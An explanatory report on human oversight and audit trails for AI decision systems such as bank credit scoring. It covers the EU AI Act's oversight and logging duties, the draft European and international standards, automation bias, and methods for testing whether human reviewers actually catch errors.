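# Human oversight and audit trails for AI systems that make business decisions

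## What human oversight of a business decision system involves

Human oversight of an AI decision system means the arrangements that let people monitor the system, understand its outputs, and override or stop it. An AI decision system is software in which a learned model produces a score, a recommendation or a decision about a person or a transaction. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, employers use them to rank job applicants, insurers use them to decide claims, and some firms use them to dismiss workers. Laws increasingly require that a person can supervise these decisions. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who propose human oversight as a safeguard typically don't specify what it should consist of.

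### A loan application from data to appeal

Suppose a woman applies to a European bank for a loan of €10,000. The Consumer Credit Directive, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union in October 2023, requires the bank to use relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial circumstances, verify it, and keep it on file. The bank may consult a credit database but not social networks. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to the European Commission, but member states have adapted their laws at different speeds. France transposed it by an order of September 2025 (Service Public, *Consumer credit*, 2025), while in October 2026 Brussels gave Spain two months to adapt its rules (Qué!, *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos*, 2026).

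A person can intervene before any model has run. If the database still lists a debt that the applicant paid off two years ago, a clerk can correct the entry. The error is much harder to notice later, because the model will compute a normal-looking score from the wrong figure.

Next, software turns the data into a score, such as an estimated 11% probability of default. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system (or has another firm develop it) and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If the bank bought the model, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank built the model, it is both. The distinction matters because the vendor, which can retrain the model, never meets the applicant, and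 the bank may be unable to change the model itself. The Act's definition of an AI system covers software that produces predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, so software that only produces a score can fall under it even when a person makes the final decision.

The score affects lending only once someone sets a threshold. Suppose a repaid loan of this size earns the bank €900 and a defaulted one costs it €9,000. Lending then breaks even where (1 − p) × 900 = p × 9,000, which gives a default probability p of about 9%. A manager who accepts more risk and raises the threshold to 12% changes the outcome for this applicant and everyone else between the two figures. The manager does this without opening any files, and affects more applicants than a loan officer could in a day.

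The bank in this example automatically approves applications below 6%, rejects those above 14%, and sends the rest to a loan officer. The officer is the reviewer, the person the deployer assigns to check, accept or change the system's outputs. A reviewer who departs from an output overrides it. The AI Act, as quoted by activeMind.legal, uses the phrase "disregard, override or reverse". For example, the officer might grant a loan after learning that the applicant's income dipped during a parental leave that has since ended. An officer with forty more files in the queue might instead reject the application based on its 11% figure alone.

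Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a general trend toward automation bias among people who reviewed debt cases with AI recommendations, although the differences were small. Overriding the model more often does not always improve decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a lender who sees a yellow flag wherever the model is uncertain. The lender may approve an applicant the model would have refused, from a group on which it had little data, but may also refuse applicants the model would have approved. If those refusals correlate with a protected characteristic, people with that characteristic can end up worse off than if the model had decided alone.

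If the officer rejects the application, the bank must inform the applicant without delay. If the assessment involved automated processing, the bank must also tell her so, and tell her about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. She may ask for a clear explanation, including the logic of the automated processing, give her own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive grants these rights whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if an officer makes the final decision. European and British data protection law instead attaches special rights to solely automated decisions, meaning those taken without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the result.

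The reviewer who handles the applicant's appeal needs an audit trail, a linked record of the inputs, model version, output, human action and reasons that lets someone reconstruct the decision. Without one, the reviewer can only assess the application again from scratch, perhaps with a model that the vendor has since updated, and cannot tell whether the first officer considered the applicant's parental leave or never saw it.

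### Four places for the reviewer

The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to four different arrangements. In the most demanding, a person must approve every case before any output takes effect. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk system that works this way. The system gives the reviewer a package that keeps the prediction, the relevant lending policy, the explanation and the financial analysis separate, so that the reviewer can inspect the basis of each before making the lending decision. This arrangement is difficult to sustain at high volume. If a bank receives 1,000 applications a day and has five officers working eight hours each, they have 2.4 minutes per file.

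If the same bank sends only a tenth of its applications to the officers, they have 24 minutes for each, which is enough to telephone an applicant. But nobody looks at the other nine tenths, and the system under review is usually the one that flags applications for the officers. It does not flag a case when it has high confidence in a wrong answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to people. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on.

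An analyst supervising the whole system monitors aggregate figures, such as approval rates by age group or the share of approved borrowers who later default, and can have the model retrained or switched off. This catches patterns that no single file reveals, though usually too late to help the applicants affected. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call this kind of supervision "human-on-the-loop" and recommend it for low-risk uses. They use "human-in-the-loop" for active involvement in the decisions themselves and "human-in-command" for ultimate authority over the system. These categories can overlap. Their on-the-loop example, a system that processes non-serious adverse events in clinical trials, combines supervision with the review of flagged cases, because the system passes the cases it cannot handle to a person.

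Waiting for complaints is the cheapest arrangement, but it covers only applicants who know they can complain and think it worth the trouble. It also gives the firm a biased sample of its errors, since hardly anyone complains about being given a loan that the bank should have refused. Auditors can correct for this by drawing their own sample. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment for EU institutions, suggests sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, for example 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes.

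Most firms could combine these arrangements, and the bank in the example already uses two by reviewing flagged cases and answering complaints. The applicant cannot tell from her letter whether anyone at the bank also monitors its decisions in aggregate.

### Monitoring, deciding, intervening

Building on a 2025 seminar, Gaube and colleagues, a group of twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, describe oversight as a control loop. Overseers monitor the system and its surroundings, assess what they see against the goals of oversight, decide whether to act, intervene if needed, and then monitor the effects. The researchers measure success by whether harms become less likely and less severe, not by whether a person is present.

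In their account, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. The loan officer, for example, needs a screen that shows twelve months of income and not only the score, needs the dip to stand out, and needs to know that this model handles temporary dips badly. Intervention requires that the overseer be capable of acting, which takes authority, skill and willingness, and that the action be feasible within the time and cost the situation allows.

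Human oversight works at several levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. In the group's worked example from hiring, overseers at these levels have different powers. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio is known to increase transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their ratings. The hiring manager sees a warning about audio quality and transcription errors, but the manager's only listed powers are to ignore that applicant's score and report the problem. A technician watches for shifts in the ratings of different groups, and either the technician or a compliance officer can stop the evaluation software altogether. Documenting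 these arrangements exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers.

A firm can meet every formal requirement of such a scheme and still lack working oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Client advisers had formal authority to override the classification. According to the EDPS, they also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The form of the outputs made it hard to judge whether they fitted the job seeker. The advisers therefore lacked both the means to monitor the system and the freedom to intervene, which a rule granting only the authority to override would not have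 given them.

Several items in the EDPS checklist address this kind of failure. An operator's task description should state their authority to override the system. Operators should be able to halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal, and should have a maximum workload per shift. The organisation should also test from time to time how they decide without the system's help. Pay matters too. The Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or proportion of applications they accept, which removes one reason for a loan officer to approve a bad loan. The rule does not address bonuses for speed, which would also discourage careful review.

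### A record, an explanation and the power to change the result

Firms that sell or use decision systems can offer logs, explanations and human review together as "accountability", but these are different things. An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did. An explanation gives the reasons for an output. Oversight is the power to change the output or stop the system.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available, and explainability means that people can understand how the system works. Auditability is the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards. A system can be auditable without being explainable if the documentation, data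 and logs are available, though the paper still considers explainability an important aid to auditing.

The rejected loan application shows that a bank can have any one of records, explanations and the power to override a decision without having the other two. One bank may log every step, but nobody there can explain the model's score and the loan officer cannot override it. Its auditors can establish exactly what happened to the applicant but cannot help her. Another bank may correctly tell her that her recent drop in income weighed most heavily, but keep no record of the model version and employ no one with the authority to reconsider. At a third, the branch manager may override any score and grant the loan based on a conversation, but if the manager writes nothing down and cannot interpret the score, the bank will never learn whether the manager corrects the model's mistakes or adds new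 ones.

Each of the three helps the others, within limits. A reviewer needs information to monitor a system, and an explanation can provide some of it, but it can also make the reviewer less vigilant. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short vignettes. When an incorrect machine recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. A firm that adds explanations as a form of oversight may therefore end up with less oversight than it had before.

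### The buyer's choice

A firm buying a decision system can choose a supervised package, which includes human review, detailed logs and explanations, or a cheaper automated package, which has little or no human review and limited records. Many offers will fall somewhere between the two. Human review takes staff time and, as Kandikatla and Radeljić point out, causes delay, which matters because firms often automate for speed.

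According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a design fault and should stay out of production until the organisation has dealt with it, so the supervised package should not be used to make up for a weak model. An automated package can be adequate for low-stakes decisions that the firm can easily reverse, which may need no more than a sample check. Decisions about credit, jobs and medical claims are rarely of that kind, and a buyer who spends less on review and records for them may find out what was missing only when someone contests a decision.

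The following cases come from lending, hiring, insurance and platform work. In these fields, a wrong output can deprive someone of a loan, a livelihood or medical treatment, and laws, lawsuits or experiments have revealed the reviewer's actual role. The cases cover different parts of oversight, from the log and the explanation to the reviewer's decision and the buyer's budget, so that a weakness in one part is not mistaken for a weakness in all of them.

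## The EU AI Act's oversight duties, applied to a bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose the bank in the loan example bought its scoring model from a software vendor. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the law's high-risk uses, so both firms will have oversight duties. Article 14 requires the vendor, as provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to appoint those people and give them what they need to oversee the system. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* notes that a bank that develops its own model has both sets of duties. Neither article applies until 2 December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

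The duties may not apply to other models in the same bank. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), software that checks customers for money laundering is often out of scope under the Commission's draft guidelines, because it usually isn't meant to assess creditworthiness. Models that weight consumer loans by risk to set the bank's capital requirement are also typically out of scope, unless the bank also uses them to score applicants.

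### What reviewers must be able to do

Under Article 14, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). In lending, the main such risk is discrimination. An officer who only spots bad loans protects the bank's money but does not serve the article's purpose.

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The vendor builds them into the software or specifies them for the bank to carry out. For example, it might show the applicant's income history on the officer's screen and instruct the bank to have an officer review every applicant with a recent break in employment. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, but if these are vague, that duty requires little of the bank.

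Article 14(4) requires the vendor to supply the system in a form that gives the bank's reviewers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Reviewers must understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. Suppose the vendor trained the model mostly on people in continuous employment, and it overestimates the risk of applicants returning from parental leave. The vendor has to tell the bank, and the bank has to tell the loan officer in a form that is usable during a busy day, such as a note that appears whenever an applicant's income dips and recovers. A sentence deep in a manual won't help. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises in its guide to Article 14 that a system should adapt its information to each group of users. In its example of software for granting public aid, officials learn in plain language how accurate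 the predictions have been and how consistent they are across similar families, while technicians receive the same information in technical terms.

Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. That is a modest requirement, since a loan officer can understand the bias and still accept every score. The summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), goes further than the article by listing "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure. The vendor could help by having the officer record a provisional view before the score appears. The bank controls the workload and whether managers discourage overrides, which were both among the problems in the Polish employment offices.

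The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. An officer can misread an 11% probability of default. If it refers to the next twelve months and the loan runs for three years, the officer can't compare it with the bank's break-even point of about 9%, which applies to the whole loan. Even an applicant with a 4% risk in each year has a risk of 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, over three years. The vendor therefore has to state what the number measures and supply tools for interpreting it, and the bank has to train its officers to use them. AESIA recommends counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the result, for example that the score would have been 7% if the applicant's income had not dipped in the spring.

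The officers who review scores must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In the ordinary sense of these words, an officer disregards a score by deciding without it, overrides it by entering a different result, and reverses a decision by undoing it after it has taken effect. The vendor has to build these functions, including a field for the officer's decision that the model can't overwrite, and the bank has to let officers use them.

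This is awkward for a bank that automatically rejects everyone above 14%. If the software sends the rejection before anyone sees the file, staff can only reverse it, and by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even at high volume. It does not particularly recommend intervention after the fact for high-risk systems, because the harm can be hard to undo. AESIA's guide is not binding, and Article 14 does not require anyone to check each loan application, although it does require two people to verify each match in remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. The example bank's officers would have only 2.4 minutes per file, so following AESIA's advice could easily lead to the merely formal approval that oversight is supposed to replace.

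Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state for a credit model is not obvious, because rejecting everyone during the stoppage would harm applicants and approving everyone would harm the bank. The sensible choices are to hold applications or return to an earlier model that the bank still trusts. The vendor supplies the switch, but the bank has to decide who may use it and who will process the waiting applications. AESIA adds that there should be a business continuity plan as well as a means of immediate deactivation.

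### The people the bank appoints

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The July 2026 amendment did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. According to *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, providers first create the basic tools for oversight, and deployers then assign and support the people who use them.

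The Act doesn't say how much competence or authority is necessary. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), draws on interviews with people who work in lending in Germany and gives some idea of what is missing today. It describes a traffic-light model. Credit bureaus supply scores, and the bank's own model turns them into a default risk. The bank immediately approves green cases and rejects red ones. Yellow cases go to risk analysts, who examine the finances and make the final decision. Most of these systems consist of fixed if-then rules and may therefore fall outside the AI Act. But a bank could replace the rules with a learned model and keep the same division of labour.

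In this arrangement, front-desk staff talk to applicants and can see their scores, but they have no power to decide an application when the result is clear. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who had seemed unable to get a mortgage until a caseworker told the adviser to process their application manually. This exception depended on the adviser asking. An adviser who treats red as final will never learn that a manual route exists, and neither will the applicant. A bank that uses a high-risk AI system and gives its reviewers authority only over yellow cases would have trouble explaining how anyone can override the output "in any particular situation".

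Employees' competence also varied. Some did not know whether their lender used rules or AI, or what the system's limitations were. The researchers warn that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. They also found that no single person or institution had a complete overview of the process, which suggests that "support" could include a specialist the officer can call to ask where a figure came from. These findings are qualitative and don't show how common each problem is. Even so, a bank would have to train employees with these knowledge gaps before assigning them oversight of a learned model.

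Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, already imposes a weaker duty that covers everyone who operates or uses AI systems for a firm. It used to require firms to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among these people. Since July 2026 it has required only measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the European Parliament and Council added that firms need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A general online course might therefore satisfy Article 4. Article 26 requires the bank to appoint people who have the necessary competence, so the course would not be enough if the loan officer finished it and still could not interpret a score.

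The bank may organise its own resources when it implements the vendor's oversight measures, so the Act sets no number of reviewers or maximum number of files per shift. Other parts of Article 26 affect the reviewers' work indirectly. The bank must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, even if the system only assists an officer's decision, and keep the logs that the system generates automatically.

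Deployers must monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think its use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system. A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law is treated as meeting the monitoring obligation. This concession avoids duplicate paperwork, but rules that exist largely to keep banks financially sound may not reveal that a model is rejecting creditworthy applicants from one group, since those applicants never default and the bank loses only their business. The Act also leaves some doubt about whether the concession covers the duty to suspend, which is in the same subparagraph as the monitoring obligation. The concession does not cover Article 26(2), so the bank must still appoint competent reviewers with real authority.

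### The draft European standard

Articles 14 and 26 contain no response times or test procedures. The EU expects harmonised standards to supply these details for providers. These are European technical standards, and once one is cited in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply. The presumption applies to the AI system, so it would help the vendor with Article 14, but the bank would still have to show that its reviewers meet Article 26.

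The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. In February 2026, VDE still described oversight as part of a standard that would also cover logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own document. DIN, the German standards institute, published the English draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to its catalogue entry for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Copies start at €105.20, but the contents page is free, and its headings go well beyond the wording of Article 14.

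A clause on risk management includes the heading "reaction timeframe". In lending, the relevant time is between the score and its effect on the applicant. If a rejection goes out within seconds, no officer can prevent it. A vendor could instead hold rejections for 24 hours so that officers can review the doubtful ones, though this would delay the answer. Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently expect some systems to act too fast for people to intervene.

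DIN's contents page divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the example bank, these could be a sample check of past decisions, the officers' review of the middle band and an analyst's monitoring of approval rates. The inclusion of retrospective review suggests that the standard will allow some checking after the fact, which AESIA discourages for high-risk systems. If the final text allows it, a vendor in Spain may find the European standard more permissive than its national agency's guide.

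"Overload and conflict" also has its own heading. Suppose a downturn pushes a quarter of the example bank's applicants into the middle band, instead of a tenth. The officers' time per file would fall from 24 minutes to 9.6, even with the same software and thresholds. A vendor who plans for this could let the bank set a daily limit on reviews and hold the remaining files until the next day. Narrowing the band would also clear the queue, but it would mean approving or rejecting more people automatically.

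The draft also has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and for testing for it, so it appears to require evidence that Article 14 does not clearly call for. The functional requirements include separate headings for disregard, override, reverse and the transition to a safe state. One clause covers measures that the vendor leaves to the deployer, with headings for the conditions for doing so and for "limitations on residual risk". The last heading may matter a good deal to banks, because a vendor could otherwise sell a weak model, write in the manual that a careful officer must catch its errors, and leave the bank to deal with them.

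ISO/IEC 42105, a parallel international document, gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems in general. The public could comment on the draft until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The document may help a bank write its procedures, but following an international standard does not by itself give the bank the AI Act's presumption of compliance.

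### Checklists, planted errors and real tests

A supervisor could check the bank's compliance by asking for documents. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, argue that this approach takes few resources but is risky. Their sample checklist covers whether someone has told the reviewer about overtrust in AI outputs, whether the reviewer has had adequate training, and whether a stop button exists. The bank could tick all three boxes even if its officers approve whatever the system recommends.

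The alternative is to test the oversight itself. Reviewers monitor a system for a set period, and researchers record whether the reviewers notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. A bank could also compare two designs, such as two kinds of explanation, and keep the one that leads to better decisions. Langer and colleagues, whose workshop paper presents an argument and no experiment, acknowledge that such studies need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that reliable conclusions often take several studies. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether a firm should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

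AESIA's guide says the vendor can include a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before launch and in later training to see whether staff notice them. In the guide's public-aid example, the software proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to mark the error and enter the right range. A bank's test could show a 3% default risk for an applicant whose existing repayments exceed her income. The guide restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could affect a real decision. As a result, officers may know they are being tested and read more carefully than usual.

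Even this method takes a lot of time to give a reliable result. Suppose the bank passes any officer who catches at least eight of ten planted errors. An officer who catches only 60% of errors would still pass about 17% of the time. With fifty planted errors and a pass mark of forty, the same officer would pass only about 0.2% of the time. But the errors have to be fairly rare, or the officer will start to expect them. If one file in twenty contains an error, fifty errors require 1,000 files. At 24 minutes per file, the test takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one officer.

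The bank can reduce this by giving each of its five officers ten planted errors and pooling the results, which takes each officer two weeks. It then learns whether the officers as a group catch errors, but it learns little about any one of them. It also has to count the correct outputs that officers change, because an officer who overrode every score would catch every planted error and still be a bad reviewer.

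Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss problems the checklist doesn't detect, such as inattentive officers at a bank with perfect paperwork. It might be better to test some firms chosen at random, regardless of their paperwork.

Some questions remain hard even with a generous budget. Fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so anyone testing whether officers catch unfair scores first has to choose one. Without a concrete standard, according to the paper, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a firm can justify it afterwards as the best available. The lack of standards may also deter small firms without a compliance department from using AI at all.

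### When the duties begin

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. In the recitals, they explain that they did so mainly because standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. EU banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

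Standards bodies missed the Commission's deadlines of April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. By then they had published a standard on quality management, but the rest, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help firms work out whether a system is high-risk. *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, by the compliance firm Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*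 (2026) leave the duties of providers and deployers to separate guidelines still to come.

Article 27 requires lenders that use AI to score people to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight. In November the European Commission published a draft template for the assessment questionnaire (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*), which is open for comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

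Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 may be exempt from the duties for much longer, because the Act will apply to them only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, paraphrases this as substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The relevant date is when the vendor first placed that type and model on the EU market. A vendor that sells its scoring model to one bank in October 2027 can therefore sell the same model to another in 2029 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. The second bank would have no Article 26 duties for it either, because the exemption covers deployers as well as providers.

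Lenders retrain their models as the economy changes, but the recital that explains the exemption for old models does not mention retraining. If retraining on new data counts as a significant change of design, the first update after December 2027 will bring a model under the Act, and vendors will have a reason to delay it even as the old model becomes less accurate. If it does not count, a vendor could keep a model current for years without designing it for oversight. In either case, the applicant can still request a human assessment under the Consumer Credit Directive, which has no such exemption.

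## The audit trail: what the draft logging standards ask and how a record is built

When the applicant asks for a human assessment of her declined loan, the reviewer has to know what happened the first time. Article 12 of the AI Act requires the vendor to build a high-risk system that automatically records events throughout its lifetime, and two draft standards describe which events. Both focus on how the system behaves, so a bank that wants to reconstruct a decision about one person will have to add its own information to the record.

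### Three purposes and a six-month minimum

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) connects the logs to three other parts of the law. The logs must capture events that could point to a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or to a substantial modification of the system. For example, if the bank changes its application form and the model starts to receive gross incomes instead of net ones, the log should show the jump in income. The logs must also let the vendor track the system's performance after the sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring, and let the bank monitor the system in daily operation.

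These purposes do not include settling an individual's complaint. Article 12 requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must also record the start and end of each use, the reference database, and the input that produced a match. Article 12 does not list required log contents for credit scoring, so a vendor could record every score and model update, include no field for the loan officer, and argue that this is enough to monitor the system.

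Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Because the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, a bank whose scoring software runs on the vendor's servers may have no duty to keep logs it can't reach, so it needs a contract that gives it a copy.

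Six months is short compared with the time people have to sue. If a German bank declines the applicant on 14 March 2028, the minimum retention period ends in September 2028. The ordinary limitation period in German civil law is three years, counted from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it, so she may be able to claim damages until the end of 2031. If the bank deletes its logs as early as Article 26 allows, neither side will have them as evidence in a later lawsuit.

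Firms also can't keep everything indefinitely, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits them from storing personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose for processing it requires. A firm can justify keeping a declined application until the limitation period for possible lawsuits ends, but it can't keep the application for twenty years just because someone might find a use for it.

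### Two standards, neither of them finished

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, went to DIN and the other national members of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, for comment on 28 May 2026. It belongs to the same series as the draft on human oversight. Its international counterpart is ISO/IEC 24970, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international document supplies the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the AI Act through an annex that matches clauses to legal requirements. A vendor will need both, because prEN 18229-1 incorporates parts of ISO/IEC 24970 by reference, along with parts of the standards on risk management and quality management.

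Progress has been slow. In October 2025 the two European bodies adopted an exceptional package of measures to speed up the AI standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The logging draft still didn't reach the comment stage until May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. Smith reports that it had become a final draft by June 2026, and the project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* already cites a 2026 edition, though the German version is still a final draft. The European edition is due in June 2027.

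Vendors that follow a published standard will be presumed compliant only once the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will first review each standard against the Act and then decide whether to cite it. After citation, an authority that doubts the logs of a vendor that follows the standard must prove what is wrong with them. If the planned dates hold, the Commission will have about six months for its review before the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. Vendors designing their logs now are working from drafts that may still change.

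### What counts as an event

prEN 18229-1 defines an event as a change of state or of circumstances. Its examples include changes in the inputs, in the accuracy of predictions, in security status and in the quality of stored data. An expected change that fails to occur is also an event. If the bank's software should send a letter within a day of each rejection and one letter doesn't go out, the log should contain an entry for the missing letter. Software that records only completed actions would leave a blank, which an auditor can easily overlook.

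ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November draft of the international standard, sorts the triggers for logging into three categories. The first is ordinary operation, in which the system logs user requests, the results it returns, software failures, and inputs that look like outliers or attacks. In the bank example, the request for a score and the resulting 11% would each produce an entry.

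Automated monitoring also triggers log entries, for instance when a separate program detects unwanted bias, model drift or inputs outside the range the vendor designed the model for. Drift means that a model's performance changes over time, often because the world no longer resembles the training data. An application from a self-employed violinist could trigger an out-of-range entry in a model built for salaried employees.

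The remaining category, human oversight, has one heading in the draft, while the other two have eleven between them. VDE summarises it as interventions by users or operators. A vendor who reads that narrowly might log only overrides, because a loan officer who accepts a score has not intervened in the usual sense. If the log for March contained twelve overrides and no acceptances, nobody could tell whether the officers changed twelve of 40 files or twelve of 2,000. A file that an officer studied for half an hour before agreeing with the model would also look the same as one nobody opened. The bank should log every review, whatever its result.

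Vendors can't list all the important events before launch. ISO/IEC's draft concedes that developers often learn what to log only once a system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on reassessing the choice continually. The engineering guide *record keeping* offers a five-step method for the first attempt. Applied to the credit model, it might go as follows:

1. The vendor describes the system's scope and the changes it already plans, such as retraining every quarter.
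2. It lists situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification. One is that the model overestimates the risk of parents returning from leave.
3. It sets a condition that would reveal the situation, such as an approval rate for these parents ten percentage points below everyone else's.
4. It works out which data would test the condition. Here they are the length of any break in income, the score and the final decision.
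5. It builds the log and reports on it.

The method depends heavily on the second step. If nobody at the vendor thinks of parental leave, the log may lack the one field that would have exposed the problem.

### More traceability where the harm is worse

Under prEN 18229-1, the vendor decides how much traceability the system needs by examining the hazardous situations it has identified. It first asks whether any of the associated harm is irreversible. If so, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which can be much longer than six months.

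The draft defines harm broadly, covering interference with fundamental rights, including economic interference, whether or not the person is aware of it. An applicant whom the bank rejects because of a discriminatory score has therefore suffered harm, even if she blames her own finances. Whether the harm is irreversible is less clear. The bank can reverse its decision a month later, but by then she may have lost the flat she needed the money for. The vendor makes this judgment, and it has an incentive to call the harm reversible because it would then need to store less data.

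How long it takes to identify harm also depends on the lender's size. Suppose a small lender receives 100 applications a day, and one in 200 comes from a parent who has just returned from leave. It approves 60% of applicants overall but only 50% of these parents. An analyst would need about 190 of the parents' files to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. The lender receives one such file every two working days, so collecting 190 would take about a year and a half. If it deleted its logs after six months, it would never have more than about 60.

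Data protection law allows the lender to keep the full record until the limitation period ends, and after that to keep only the score, the decision and the break in income for statistical checks. An unusual loan in a small town can identify the borrower even after the name is removed, so the lender may also have to replace exact dates and amounts with ranges.

A log kept for a long time may still not explain an individual decision. In a note on Article 12, prEN 18229-1 describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. In the applicant's case, a log could pass this test by showing that the right model ran on the right kind of application and returned 11%, without showing why the officer said no.

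### Who may read the log, and who may delete it

ISO/IEC's draft has separate clauses on log access for providers, users of the system and third parties. According to VDE, the firm's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete entries. A third party may have access only if it has the necessary permissions and can guarantee that it will store the logs securely and delete them when it no longer needs them. The firm must keep logs it needs for legal purposes in lasting storage with backups, but it need not keep the rest.

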